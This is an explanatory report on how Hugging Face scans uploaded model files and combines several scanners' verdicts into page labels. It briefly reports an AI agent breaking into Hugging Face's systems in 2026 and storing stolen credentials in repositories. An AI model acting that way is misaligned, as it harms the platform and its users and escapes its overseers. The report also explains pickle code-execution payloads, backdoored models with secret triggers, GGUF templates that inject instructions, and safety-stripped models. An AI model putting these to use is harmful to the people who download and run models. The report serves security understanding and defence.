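# How model hubs scan uploaded files and warn the people who download them

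## What is a model hub, and why does it scan what people upload?

A model hub is a website where people publish AI model files for anyone to download. Training a model from scratch takes a lot of computing power, so engineers and companies often start from one that somebody else has trained. The largest hub is Hugging Face, whose *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026. According to AI World's *Hugging Face's two million models and counting* (2025), the hub took more than 1,000 days from March 2022 to reach its first million models, then 335 days to add the second million.

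Around the time the hub passed its first million, users were creating a new repository every ten seconds, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face is growing fast*. That is more than 8,000 a day, too many for staff to inspect by hand, so Hugging Face scans the files automatically and shows the results on the project's page. It scans them because some model files can run code on the computer that opens them, and the person opening the file usually does not know the person who made it.

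Hugging Face began in 2016 as a chatbot company, and its chief executive is Clément Delangue. In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion and promised to keep the platform open to all, as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026). On 4 December the deal was still waiting for regulators, and Nvidia aimed to close it in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). The US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, as Stan reported in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026).

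### From upload to use

A real model, flair/ner-english-fast, can serve as the example. It picks out the names of people, places and other things in English text. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper on loading risky model files safely, uses it as a test case.

To publish the model, its makers created a repository, a project on the hub that holds the model files, some settings, a page describing the contents, and sometimes code. The hub records each later change to a repository as a commit with its own identifier. The version that Kellas and colleagues tested has the identifier f75577b. Because each commit remains available, a user can ask for exactly that version even after the makers upload a newer one. Publishers can also sign a commit with a cryptographic key. Hugging Face recommends signed commits in *Pickle Scanning*, a page of its documentation, but cautions that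 a signature guarantees where a file came from, not that the file is safe.

Another person who wants to use the model can open the repository page in a browser, read the description and click on the file. The model's documentation offers a shorter way, a single call in the Python programming language, `SequenceTagger.load`, which relies on two pieces of software. One is a download client, usually Hugging Face's own Python package, huggingface_hub, which fetches the files from the hub without the user opening the web page. The client downloads the newest commit unless the user names a particular one, so the same line of code can fetch different files next month.

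A loading library then opens the model file, reads the model's weights (the millions of numbers that training produced) and rebuilds the model in memory so it can be used. PyTorch, Transformers and Keras are well-known loading libraries. This model needs Flair, a more specialised library built on PyTorch.

A malicious model file can sit on a disk harmlessly until a loading library opens it. A call like the one above downloads the file and opens it in one step, so the user has no natural moment to inspect it first.

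### Why opening a pickle can run code

The Flair model is stored in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. PyTorch adopted pickle for model weights because it can store almost anything a Python program holds in memory. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object. When a program loads the file, Python carries out the instructions in order and keeps the intermediate results on a stack, a pile from which it takes the top item first.

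A pickle of plain data needs only simple instructions. Hugging Face's documentation shows one that holds a single sentence of text. It has five instructions, and the main one puts the text on the stack. Some complicated objects can only be rebuilt if Python calls a function, such as one that reads weights from a second file. The format therefore has an instruction that imports a function by name and another that calls it. A programmer can choose which function a saved object calls when it loads, and with which inputs.

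Nothing in the format limits that choice to sensible functions. The documentation demonstrates this with a harmless file. It takes a pickle containing the text "my friend needs to know this" and adds a few instructions at the front:

| Instruction in the file | What Python does on opening it |
|---|---|
| GLOBAL | Imports `exec`, a built-in function that runs any text as Python code, and puts it on the stack |
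| MARK, UNICODE, TUPLE | Put the text `print("you've been pwned !")` on the stack as the input for a function |
| REDUCE | Takes the function and its input off the stack and calls the one with the other, so the line appears on the screen |
| SHORT_BINUNICODE | Puts the friend's message on the stack |
| STOP | Hands the top item, the message, to the program that opened the file |

The program receives exactly the data it should. If the added line had printed nothing, the user would have seen no sign that anything else had happened.

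A pickle cannot contain a function of its own and can only name functions that already exist on the machine that opens it. This restriction gives little protection, because every copy of Python includes `exec`, which runs any Python code the file supplies, and `os.system`, which passes a command to the operating system. An attacker who replaces the `print` line with a call to either function can do whatever the user's own account can do.

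People have known about this since at least 2011, and attackers have used it. Kellas and colleagues report that researchers have found malicious pickles on Hugging Face that profile the victim's computer, steal passwords and access keys, or open a reverse shell, which connects the victim's computer to the attacker's and lets the attacker run commands on it. They write that almost all the malicious models on the hub are pickles, and they cite earlier research in which the rate of malicious uploads rose fivefold in a year.

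Python includes a tool, pickletools, that makes it possible to inspect a pickle safely by listing its instructions without running them. Hugging Face built its own pickle check on this tool. A program that examines a file without running it is called a static scanner. Interpreting the list is the hard part, because harmless models also import and call functions, sometimes unusual ones from small libraries. A function call alone therefore doesn't show that a file is dangerous, and the scanner has to judge whether the specific function is suspicious in that file.

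### Safetensors, and the code that other files carry

To address this problem, Hugging Face released Safetensors in September 2022, a format that stores only a model's numbers and a description of their layout. The description gives the name, shape and starting position of each block of numbers. To load a file, a library reads the description and copies the numbers into memory. The format has no instruction for importing or calling anything, so an attacker can't use it to call `exec` as in the example above. Kellas and colleagues treat it as secure and point to independent audits.

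Safetensors protects only the weights file, and the same repository can also contain executable code. Some models have a design that the Transformers library does not support, so their makers include the missing Python code in the repository. If the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` option, Transformers downloads and runs that code. An attacker can therefore run malicious code without hiding it in the weights.

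Keras files have a weakness closer to pickle's. A Keras model is a series of layers, and one type, the Lambda layer, can store an arbitrary Python function in the model file. Kellas and colleagues list HDF5, the format of older Keras files, among the formats that permit executable content during loading.

GGUF, a single-file format introduced in August 2023 for running language models on one's own computer, stores a chat template along with the model's weights. The template is a short script that arranges the user's messages into the text the model receives. If software runs the template without restricting what it can do, the template can run an attacker's code. Even a restricted template can add instructions to every conversation, which puts the answers the user receives at risk rather than the computer. A scanner that checks only pickle files will detect neither problem.

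### How common pickle models still are

If most people had moved to safetensors, the pickle problem would be mainly historical. To check whether they had, Kellas and colleagues measured the hub at ten points between January 2023 and March 2025. They took the first seven measurements from two existing datasets and collected the last three themselves. They looked only at repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, a group that grew from 2,296 to 16,661 over the period. They classified files by extension, counting any file ending in .pkl, .pt or .bin as a pickle.

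In March 2025, 44.9% of these repositories contained at least one pickle file. Together they had more than 2.1 billion downloads a month, and the number was rising.

The hub counts downloads per repository, not per file. About 1.7 billion of the 2.1 billion downloads went to repositories that offered the model both as a pickle and as safetensors, and many of those users will have loaded only the safetensors copy. A better measure of exposure is the number of downloads from repositories with pickles and no safetensors alternative, which was more than 400 million a month. The share of repositories in this group is less clear, because the paper gives it as 21% but also gives a count of 4,553, which would be 27% of 16,661. File extensions are also a rough guide, as the researchers acknowledge, since a file's name does not prove what is in it.

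The sample also leaves out nearly all of the hub's models. Hugging Face hosted about 1.8 million models in July 2025, so the 16,661 popular ones in the study were around 1% of the total. The study has no figures for the less popular rest, where a stranger's throwaway upload is more likely to be. It does show that pickles were common among the models people used. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 29 came only as pickles. More than 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Intel also came only in that format, so a hub that refused pickles would have excluded models from some of its best-known publishers.

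Kellas and colleagues expected the risk from pickle files to last several more years. PyTorch was still the main tool for building models, its users were accustomed to pickle, and converting a model to another format can go wrong. Publishers who did convert often kept the old pickle file for people with older software.

The mix of file formats has probably changed since March 2025, when repositories that offered only safetensors or GGUF drew few downloads compared with those that had pickle files. In late October 2026, the hub's list of trending models included two repositories with GGUF in their names that each showed more than a million downloads. They are a reason not to treat the 44.9% as current, though two popular repositories can't replace a new survey.

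### Detecting, telling and stopping

A hub that receives a dangerous file can detect it, tell users about it, or stop the download. It can do any one of these without the others, although the word "scanning" is easily used for all three.

Hugging Face scans uploaded files with its own checks and those of several security companies. Each scanner gives each file a verdict, such as "No issue" or "Unsafe", which protects people only if a person or program acts on it.

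To warn users, the hub combines the verdicts into an overall label on the repository page. For example, Hugging Face's pickle check finds some of the Flair model's imports suspicious, and the page highlights them. The file stayed available, and the model gained more than a million downloads. To establish that the model is harmless, Kellas and colleagues went through the file's operations by hand and then read the Flair library's source code to confirm that it needed them. That is more work than anyone can expect of an ordinary user. Users may also never see the label, because they can load the model with one line of Python without visiting the page.

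A hub can also stop a download by no longer serving the file. Hugging Face did this in early October 2026 to a version of the language model GLM-5.3 that its uploader advertised as "abliterated for offensive cyber", meaning that someone had removed the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that similar models from the same uploader stayed up, one of them behind a form in which users must accept conditions before they get the files. These models are dangerous because of what people might do with them, and a hub may well apply different rules to a malicious pickle, which attacks whoever opens it.

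A hub that blocks suspicious files can also block harmless ones. If Hugging Face had withheld every file with a suspicious import, a false alarm (a warning on a harmless file) would have cut off everyone who relied on the Flair model. A warning label keeps the file available and lets users decide whether to use it, but they also take on the risk.

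## How does Hugging Face scan an uploaded file?

Suppose the makers of the Flair model retrain it and upload a new weights file. The upload creates a commit, which starts the scanning. According to *Malware Scanning*, a page of Hugging Face's documentation, a malware scanner reads every file in a repository, including the weights, the settings and any code.

The new file first waits in a queue. Hugging Face tells users to allow up to a few minutes for a result, and the file has no badge beside its name until then. A badge can also be missing because the scan failed, so users can't tell from a missing badge whether the scan is pending or has failed.

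The file is already public while it waits to be scanned, and the wait can last much longer than a few minutes. On 27 March 2026 somebody uploaded a malicious file disguised as a Qwen2 language model. According to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), three days later some of the scanners still showed "Queued", the rest showed "No issue", and the download count was 108. The uploader made the last of twelve commits on 28 March, so the final version may have been in the queue for only two days. One case can't show how common such delays are.

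When a scan finishes, Hugging Face shows the result next to the file. If a scanner finds any file unsafe, Hugging Face shows a warning for the whole repository. It advises the owner to remove the suspicious file, after which the repository appears safe again. Removing the file creates a new commit, but the file remains in the repository's history as part of the earlier commit.

Hugging Face now uses results from five separate checks, which it added over several years. The checks differ a good deal in what they can detect in the same file.

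### ClamAV and known malware

The two oldest checks are ClamAV and Hugging Face's own pickle check. Both were running while Hugging Face was still experimenting with Safetensors, which it released in 2022.

ClamAV is a free, open-source antivirus program from Talos, Cisco's security research group. Like other antivirus programs, it compares each file with signatures, which are patterns that researchers have taken from known malware. If someone added a known Windows virus to the Flair repository, ClamAV would probably detect it.

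Malicious pickles are harder to catch this way, because a few lines that call `os.system` may not resemble any earlier malware. Hugging Face acknowledged in its early documentation that ClamAV caught many dangerous files but did not cover pickle exploits.

Cisco set out to close that gap in 2025. Its Foundation AI team now provides the platform that scans every public file on the hub, using an updated version of ClamAV. Cisco wrote that ClamAV can now detect, in milliseconds, code that runs on loading in common model formats such as .pt and .pkl. ClamAV 1.5 also recognises that a file is an AI model, so Cisco can write detection rules that apply only to models. The arrangement with Hugging Face dates from between April 2025, when Cisco launched the Foundation AI team, and mid-August, by which time GIXtools' *Cisco teams with Hugging Face for AI model anti-malware* had reported it.

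*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports a small independent test of ClamAV on files built to exploit flaws in Keras and in skops, a library for sharing models made with the scikit-learn toolkit. ClamAV returned "No issue" every time. The researchers had expected this because ClamAV is a general-purpose malware scanner and isn't designed to find attacks specific to one machine-learning library. The result does not contradict Cisco's claim about pickles, since Cisco gave only .pt and .pkl as examples of the formats it had added.

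### Listing what a pickle imports

Hugging Face wrote its own check for the problem ClamAV originally missed. The check runs whenever someone uploads a pickle file, including the `pytorch_model.bin` files that usually contain PyTorch models. It uses picklescan, an open-source tool that Hugging Face developed with Microsoft.

The tool reads the pickle's instructions in order, without running them, and records every function or class that the file would import. Some import instructions take the name from the stack instead of containing it directly, so the tool also has to work out what text the file put there. Hugging Face compares the names with its lists of safe and unsafe imports. Users can click a button labelled "Pickle" to see the full list, with any suspicious entries highlighted.

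For the demonstration pickle described earlier, the important entry in the list would be `exec`. The check records which functions a file imports but not how the file uses them, so the entry would be the same whether the file printed a joke or stole the user's passwords. This hardly matters for `exec`, which almost no legitimate model needs, but it matters more for the Flair model, whose suspicious imports are harmless.

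The scan is also limited by its lists, which Hugging Face maintains on a best-effort basis. Hugging Face does not audit Python packages for safety, and it tells users that the final judgement is theirs. Its documentation proposes a stricter check that would flag any pickle that imports something outside an allow list. A single line in that list, such as `numpy.*`, could approve a whole library. This check would catch dangerous functions that nobody had thought to ban, but it would also flag harmless models that use small libraries unless somebody had approved those libraries first.

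### Guardian and defined threat types

In October 2024 Hugging Face added Guardian, a scanner from the security company Protect AI. The two companies announced the change in *Hugging Face Teams Up with Protect AI*. Guardian automatically scans public model repositories when their owners upload files. Hugging Face redesigned its results display at the same time to show several scanners' findings side by side.

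Guardian compares files with a catalogue of threat types, each with its own code and a public explanation. A threat type describes something a model file can do or contain, so it can match a file that nobody has seen before, unlike an antivirus signature, which matches particular malware. The entries below come from Protect AI's April 2025 update, *4M Models Scanned*, except for the Keras entry, which Guardian reported in the independent test.

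| Threat type | What Guardian has found |
|---|---|
| PAIT-ARV-100 | An archive that can write files to other places on the computer when a program loads it |
| PAIT-JOBLIB-101 | Suspicious code that runs when a program opens a Joblib file, a format related to pickle |
| PAIT-KERAS-301 | A layer in a Keras model that is not one of Keras's own |
| PAIT-TF-200 | A backdoor built into the structure of a TensorFlow model |
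| PAIT-LMAFL-300 | Malicious code that can run while someone uses a llamafile, a file that combines a model with the program that runs it |

Guardian unpacks compressed archives, including archives within archives, and examines the models inside. For pickle and PyTorch files, it also traces the order in which the stored code would run, which goes further than listing imports.

Some threat types also match models made without harmful intent, such as those with custom Keras layers, which many researchers design. Protect AI accepts this because it treats any ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe, whatever the author intended. It reasons that attackers can make harmful code look innocent, so a scanner that flagged only obvious attacks would miss disguised ones.

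A catalogue of this kind depends on someone describing the threat first. Guardian flagged a Keras attack by the researchers who tested ClamAV, under PAIT-KERAS-301. They were not very surprised, since Hugging Face had announced new threat types after they published the flaw and had cited it as an example. Guardian did not flag either of their two skops attacks.

Protect AI gets many of its descriptions from huntr, its bug bounty programme, which rewards outside researchers for reporting security flaws. In October 2024 it began asking them for ways to hide an attack in a model file. By April 2025 it had received more than 200 reports, and it used them to improve the checks that Guardian runs on the hub.

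### What Protect AI's totals count

By 1 April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models.

Protect AI does not define an "issue", but the 352,000 issues must be individual findings, not malicious models, because there were nearly seven per affected model. One model can have issues in several files, and a model with many versions may add to the count repeatedly. The figure also combines "unsafe" and "suspicious" findings, and both groups can include harmless models because Protect AI flags code regardless of its purpose.

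The count of 51,700 models is more useful. If a model here means a repository, Guardian had flagged something in about 3.7% of the repositories it had scanned. The share that would harm a user could be far smaller.

These appear to be the latest totals Protect AI has published, and they cover fewer than half as many repositories as there are models on the hub now.

### JFrog and the code inside the file

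Hugging Face added JFrog's scanner to its hub on 4 March 2025. JFrog sells tools for managing and securing software, and had worked with Hugging Face since 2023. In its announcement, JFrog (2025) criticized the existing scanners for flagging files because they contained code, or called a function that attackers often use, without finding out what the code did.

JFrog's scanner also begins by looking for embedded code. It extracts any code it finds and decompiles it, turning the compact form that a computer runs back into something close to what a programmer wrote. It then converts the result into a standard form, so that the same action looks the same in different files, and examines how the code uses each function. Finally, it discards findings that turn out to be harmless. This is still static scanning, since JFrog never runs the model.

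The extra work can help a scanner judge uses of the Python function `getattr`, which fetches part of an object by name. Legitimate machine-learning libraries often use it, but an attacker can use it to fetch `os.system`. JFrog describes a harmless test file that the hub had already marked "Unsafe". In that file, `getattr` fetched the standard function that passes an image through an object-detection model. A list of imports contains `getattr` in both cases, so a scanner can distinguish them only by checking what the function fetches.

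Keras Lambda layers pose a similar problem. JFrog found a model called MustEr/vgg16_light that the hub had marked only as suspicious because it contained a Lambda layer, as many legitimate models do. JFrog decoded the layer and found a command to open the Windows calculator. That command does no damage, but an attacker could replace it with one that downloads malware.

The other scanners had marked another of JFrog's examples as safe. When loaded, the file used an ordinary function of the Transformers library to fetch and open a second model, which contained the harmful code. The first file had no harmful commands of its own, so a scanner can detect the danger only if it accounts for what the library function does.

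In a press release on the same day, JFrog (2025) reported finding 25 malicious models that no other scanner on the hub had identified. The company also claimed that its method would remove more than 96% of existing false alarms. Both figures come from JFrog's own evaluation of its competitors. However, on the JFrog page of its *Third-party scanner* documentation, Hugging Face also says the scanner's purpose is to reduce false alarms, and adds that the code it sees in model weights is not always malicious.

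JFrog also promised users a "JFrog Certified" checkmark on models that had passed its scans, and a public website that would describe each type of threat and explain why JFrog had dismissed a finding. The decompiled code is available only in JFrog's own product.

### VirusTotal, fingerprints and whole files

VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that collects the findings of many antivirus programs, joined the hub on 22 October 2025. The joint announcement, *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security* (xcid and bquintero, 2025), said that VirusTotal would continuously scan more than 2.2 million public model and dataset repositories, though the process it describes is closer to a look-up than a scan.

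When someone opens a repository or file page, the hub compares each file's hash with VirusTotal's records. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. Identical copies have the same hash, and changing a single character produces a different one. If VirusTotal has already analysed the exact file, the hub retrieves its status (clean or malicious) and details such as how many programs detected a threat and whether the file belongs to a known attack campaign. The page also links to VirusTotal's public report (VirusTotal, 2025).

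This works well for malware that already circulates elsewhere. It would probably reveal nothing about the new Flair weights, because VirusTotal could not have analysed a file created that day. VirusTotal has been adding tools for model formats, including picklescan and ModelScan, as well as a language model that explains what code does. When the hub sends only a file's hash, those tools can help its users only if somebody else has sent VirusTotal the same file.

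In the October 2025 announcement, xcid and bquintero said that Hugging Face shared no raw file contents with VirusTotal. But HiddenLayer, another AI security company, reports in *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) that Hugging Face uploaded all the files in two public repositories to VirusTotal, where subscribers can still obtain them. The two were among the repositories an AI agent used to store its tools and stolen data when it broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

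Both accounts may be accurate. Hugging Face could have started sending whole files after the launch, or it could have made an exception for these repositories while it investigated the break-in. HiddenLayer does not explain how it knows who uploaded the files, and Hugging Face does not appear to have revised its original statement. The primary sources therefore show that Hugging Face sent only fingerprints when the service began, but they do not show what it sends today.

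For most public models the difference is small, since anyone can download the files. The difference matters more when someone publishes a password or private data by mistake, because deleting the file from the hub would not remove a copy VirusTotal had already received. The files in HiddenLayer's case contained access credentials, including a database credential that would remain valid until someone replaced it.

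Hugging Face does not seem to have dropped any scanner since it added VirusTotal. In July 2026 its documentation still had pages for both Protect AI and JFrog. Hugging Face has also announced a wider partnership with Google Cloud that draws on VirusTotal, Google Threat Intelligence and the security firm Mandiant. The partnership is meant to cover models, datasets and Spaces, which are applications that users run on the hub, but the announcement does not describe a new scanning method.

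### Formats and results

The scanners overlap most on pickle and cover other formats unevenly. JFrog's documentation page *Detecting Malicious AI Models* (October 2026) gives the most precise list of formats. JFrog's scanner identifies a file's type from its first bytes as well as its extension, so renaming a pickle should not be enough to hide it.

| Check | Formats that its operator names | What the user gets |
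|---|---|---|
| ClamAV | All files, with added checks for model formats such as .pt and .pkl | An "ok" or "infected" badge |
| Pickle imports | Any pickle, including `pytorch_model.bin` | A list of imports, with suspicious ones highlighted |
| Guardian | Pickle, PyTorch, Joblib, Keras, TensorFlow, ONNX, llamafile | An alert and a link to a report on the threat type |
| JFrog | Pickle, PyTorch, Joblib, Dill, NumPy, HDF5, TensorFlow SavedModel, Paddle, GGUF | A result with an explanation of the threat |
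| VirusTotal | Any format, if VirusTotal already knows the exact file | A status and a link to a public report |

Scanners that support different formats can look for different threats. Guardian checks ONNX files, which are used to move models between programs, for backdoors. A model's structure can make it give a fixed answer to a secret trigger, and this attack doesn't need to run code on the user's computer. For GGUF files, JFrog is concerned with code that runs when someone prompts the model, well after it has loaded.

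The formats a scanner covers also change over time. In March 2025, JFrog named ONNX and Keras among the formats it handled. Its October 2026 list includes the older Keras extensions .h5 and .hdf5, but not .keras or .onnx. That list is for Xray, JFrog's commercial scanner, and may not exactly match what the version on the hub covers.

### Whether old files get a new scan

Scanners improve, and a file that passed in 2024 might fail today. Whether it gets a second examination is surprisingly hard to establish.

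In March 2025, Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* documentation listed two triggers for a scan, a new commit and a visit to the repository page. The July 2026 version mentions only the commit. Hugging Face may have stopped scanning on visits or just shortened the text. It has not said whether a commit triggers a scan of every file or only those that changed, so even a repository with frequent commits could have old scan results for unchanged files.

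Old files seem to get scanned when a new scanner is added. At Guardian's launch, mcpotato and sean-pai warned that catching up on the hub's more than one million model repositories would take some time. Protect AI's figure of 1.41 million repositories less than six months later suggests that it scanned most of them. JFrog also offered scanning for all models on the hub, not just new uploads, from its first day.

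Protect AI wrote that its new detection methods applied automatically to scans on the hub, but it did not promise to repeat earlier scans. It also reported that its scanner, Guardian, answered 226 million requests from Hugging Face in the 30 days before April 2025, with a response time of 7.94 milliseconds. Most of these requests were probably for stored results, because there were about 50 times as many requests as model versions Guardian had ever scanned, and 7.94 milliseconds is far too short to read a large model.

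JFrog's Xray scans public models every few hours, and its documentation emphasises new and updated ones. VirusTotal is the clearest exception to this emphasis, because the hub looks up the file's hash each time someone opens the page. If VirusTotal reclassifies a file as malicious, the next visitor should see the new status even if nobody has changed the repository.

For the other checks, users have no published assurance that an old "No issue" result reflects later updates to the scanner. This affects anyone who pins a download to a specific commit, because its result may be as old as the file.

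### Private repositories

Hugging Face's own checks appear to cover private repositories, which organisations often use for their own models or for adapted copies of public ones. Its documentation refers to scanning "every file of your repositories" and makes no exception for private ones.

The outside companies' scanners are described more narrowly, as covering public files. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* documentation limits Guardian to files in public repositories, the VirusTotal announcement covers public models and datasets, and JFrog's documentation describes scanning public model repositories. Cisco wrote that it would scan every public file, so it is unclear how Hugging Face runs ClamAV on private files now that Cisco provides the platform.

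Hugging Face has a good reason to limit outside scans to public repositories, since a company might object if its hub sent confidential models to a third party. But a private copy of a public model can receive fewer checks than the original. Hugging Face does not explain whether the outside scanners examine a private repository as soon as its owner makes it public, or only after the next commit.

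### What the security companies gain

None of the four companies gave financial terms when it announced its partnership. Hugging Face invites other security companies to contact it about adding their own results, so the arrangement is not exclusive. The four companies advertise their products alongside the partnership, so they probably benefit from the publicity.

Protect AI and JFrog both show warnings on the hub and sell tools that act on them. Automatic blocking is for paying customers. Protect AI's partnership announcement promoted Guardian's ability to keep models that fail a security check out of a company's systems. JFrog sells Curation, which blocks downloads of high-risk models, and Catalog, which shows the decompiled code behind a finding. Developers who see JFrog's name on a model page are potential customers for both products.

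The partnerships also teach security companies about new types of attack on the hub, which helps them improve the scanners they sell elsewhere. Cisco runs a system called Cerberus that inspects models as they enter the hub and passes the findings to its firewalls, email filters and other security products. Customers of one product, Secure Access, can block models that may contain malware, have risky licences or come from countries they consider politically sensitive. VirusTotal wrote that its partnership with Hugging Face would expand its research into threats to AI models.

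Hugging Face gets specialised scanning for millions of files and the work of several security research teams. The companies that supply the scanning also stand to gain business if the problem looks serious. JFrog criticised rival scanners in the same post that offered a free trial, and Protect AI followed its count of 352,000 issues with an invitation to book a demonstration.

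## How do several scanners' verdicts become one label on the page?

A file can have results from ClamAV, the pickle check, Guardian, JFrog and VirusTotal. These results often conflict because each check looks for different things and supports different formats. Hugging Face puts one overall label, such as "Safe" or "Unsafe", beside the file, and visitors can look up the separate results.

The hub first combines the scanners' verdicts on a file into a label for that file, then uses the files' labels to decide whether the whole repository needs a warning. Its documentation explains only the second step, in which visitors to the repository see a message if at least one file is unsafe. Researchers in Milan worked out the first step by uploading test files and watching which labels appeared.

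### What a visitor sees

A repository page opens on the model card, the publisher's description of the model. The scan results are under another tab, "Files and versions". Hugging Face's test repository *hf-internal-testing/unsafe-model* shows what a warning looks like there. Above the list of files is the sentence "This model has 1 file scanned as unsafe." Further down, the entry for the unsafe file has the heading "Detected Pickle imports (1)" and, under it, the name of the import, `__builtin__.exec`, the same function that the demonstration pickle used. A link beside it leads to advice on fixing the problem.

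Each file can also have a badge. In a similar test repository, Hugging Face's *mcpotato/43-eicar-street*, a settings file has a "Safe" badge, while a test file for antivirus programs and a pickle have "Unsafe" badges. The pickle's only listed import is `sys.exit`, a function that makes Python quit. A file that steals passwords can therefore have the same badge as one that only closes the program.

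Visitors who want to know more can open the pickle button's list of imports or follow links to the outside companies' reports. The hub also shows a short message about the problem. The security company Mend rechecks some of the models that Hugging Face flags, and its documentation page *Hugging Face Unsafe Models* lists the original messages next to what Mend's researchers found:

| Message on the hub | Repository | What Mend found |
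|---|---|---|
| "This file contains imports that may be unsafe." | ykilcher/totally-harmless-model | Opens a web browser when it loads |
| The same | Bingsu/adetailer | Harmless |
| "This file contains imports that require your attention." | mkiani/gpt2-runpy | Opens a browser and prints malicious code |
| The same | anusha/t5-base-finetuned-wikiSQL-sql-to-en | Harmless |
| "This file is vulnerable to threat(s) PAIT-PYTCH-100." | omershelef/mytest-omer | Prints a message into an image |

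The second message sounds milder than the first, but Mend found both a harmful file and a harmless one with each message. These examples show that a visitor can't tell from the wording whether a file is harmful. Mend chose which examples to publish, so they can't show how often either message is right.

A company's own report has more detail, including the date of its last scan. For the first test repository above, Protect AI's *hf-internal-testing / unsafe-model* gives an "Unsafe" verdict dated 2 November 2024 and lists four versions of the repository. Protect AI had scanned only the newest. The other three are marked "Never scanned", and two of them already contained the unsafe file. Someone who had pinned a download to either of those two would find no verdict for it in the report, although the newest version's verdict concerns the same file.

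### Where a visitor could miss the warning

Most of this information is on the second tab, so a person who reads only the model card on the opening tab and copies the line of Python it recommends could miss the scan results. For example, Hugging Face uses the repository *mcpotato/42-eicar-street* to demonstrate its scanners, but the text on the repository's opening tab doesn't warn about the dangerous files inside.

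Protect AI's *Taking Security at Face Value* reports that Hugging Face also applied its repository warning banner inconsistently. Protect AI, which was not yet a Hugging Face partner, had compared the hub's results with those of its own open-source scanner. In two repositories, sheigel/best-llm and ModelsForAll/First_Clean_Experiment, Hugging Face had detected dangerous calls in a file, but the repository had no banner. Protect AI was about to sell a competing form of protection, but it named the repositories, so readers could check. The finding predates the hub's October 2024 redesign of its results display and may no longer hold.

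A warning can also concern a file that the visitor would never open. Many repositories contain `training_args.bin`, a pickle of the model's fine-tuning settings. The usual way of loading a model doesn't read this file, so Mend leaves a model out of its rechecks if this is the only file flagged. The hub's message gives the number of unsafe files, and a visitor has to look through the list to see whether they include the model's weights.

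### From "No virus" to "Safe"

The hub's labels used to be narrower. An older version of Hugging Face's file page for *42-eicar-street/danger.dat* shows a "No virus" badge next to a pickle that imports `eval`, another function that runs text as Python code. Both results were correct, because ClamAV had found no known virus and the pickle check had found a dangerous import. But a hurried reader could easily have thought "No virus" meant the file was safe.

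After the redesign of October 2024, visitors to a file's page could compare several companies' verdicts. An overall badge avoids the confusion in the `danger.dat` example, since one dangerous import is enough to change it to "Unsafe". However, "Safe" is a much broader claim than the older badge's "No virus", which gave the result of one test. It describes the whole file, though the hub can base it only on what its scanners were able to examine.

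According to DEVOPSdigest's *JFrog Integrates with Hugging Face* (2025), the promised "JFrog Certified" checkmark would appear prominently, so a model that JFrog cleared but another scanner flagged could have both a checkmark and a warning.

### The Milan experiment

Gabriele Digregorio and colleagues at Politecnico di Milano tested the hub's scanners for *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*. They had found six previously unknown flaws in Keras and skops, a library for sharing scikit-learn models, each of which let a model file run code when loaded. The Keras flaws bypassed its safe mode, a setting meant to prevent this. Two of the skops flaws exploited a mismatch between what the library checked and what it loaded. In the third, skops silently fell back to a less secure loader if a file wasn't in its own format.

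The researchers wanted to know whether the hub would catch such a file after the software's own protection had failed. They asked Hugging Face for permission, then uploaded one file for each flaw. Each file opened a command shell, a program for typing commands to the operating system, and made no attempt to disguise this. They ran the test several weeks after the flaws became public, so the scanning companies had had some time to respond.

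To include ordinary files for comparison, they also made three Keras models: one with no Lambda layer, one with a Lambda layer that did nothing, and one with a Lambda layer that opened a shell. They saved each in the current .keras format and the older HDF5 format. The malicious HDF5 model was identical to one of the six exploit files, which left eleven different files, seven malicious and four harmless.

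ClamAV returned "No issue" for all eleven and picklescan returned "not a pickle", so every warning came from Protect AI or JFrog:

| File | Protect AI | JFrog | Label on the hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras exploit 1 | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Keras exploit 2 | Suspicious | Queued | None |
| Keras exploit 3 (HDF5, malicious Lambda layer) | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Skops exploit 1 | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
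| Skops exploit 2 | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| Skops exploit 3 (a pickle) | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Malicious Lambda layer (.keras) | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Harmless Lambda layer (both formats) | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| No Lambda layer (both formats) | No issue | No issue | Safe |

Digregorio and colleagues concluded that the label is the most severe verdict from any scanner. Every file that finished scanning fits that rule, but none had "Suspicious" as its worst verdict, so the test doesn't directly show what label such a file would get. JFrog's complaint that the hub had marked MustEr/vgg16_light only as suspicious suggests that the label can also be "Suspicious", the middle value.

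Hugging Face has not published the rule and may have changed it since the test. The test did not include VirusTotal, which joined later. Hugging Face's documentation menu had no page for VirusTotal in July 2026, and it is unclear how a VirusTotal detection affects the label.

### How the rule handled the test files

The first Keras exploit shows the benefit of using the most severe verdict as the label. Protect AI caught it with a recently added threat type, and visitors saw "Unsafe" even though JFrog had missed it. The label was also correct for the malicious Lambda layer in the .keras file, which JFrog caught and Protect AI missed.

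If "Suspicious" counts as a warning, Protect AI and JFrog each flagged three of the seven malicious files. They overlapped on only one, so together they flagged five, which is the benefit a hub hopes for when it adds scanners. The file they both flagged was a pickle that picklescan had ignored because of its .skops extension. When the researchers changed the extension to .pkl, .pt, .h5 or .onnx, picklescan recognised the file as a pickle and flagged it.

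The harmless Lambda layer did nothing, but Protect AI marked it "Suspicious" because Guardian's threat type covers any Lambda layer, whatever is inside. JFrog marked it "Unsafe", and its report referred to Lambda layers containing malicious code, though this one contained none. Both verdicts were wrong, and the hub used the harsher one. The publisher of a harmless Keras model with a custom step would have received the same warning as someone distributing malware.

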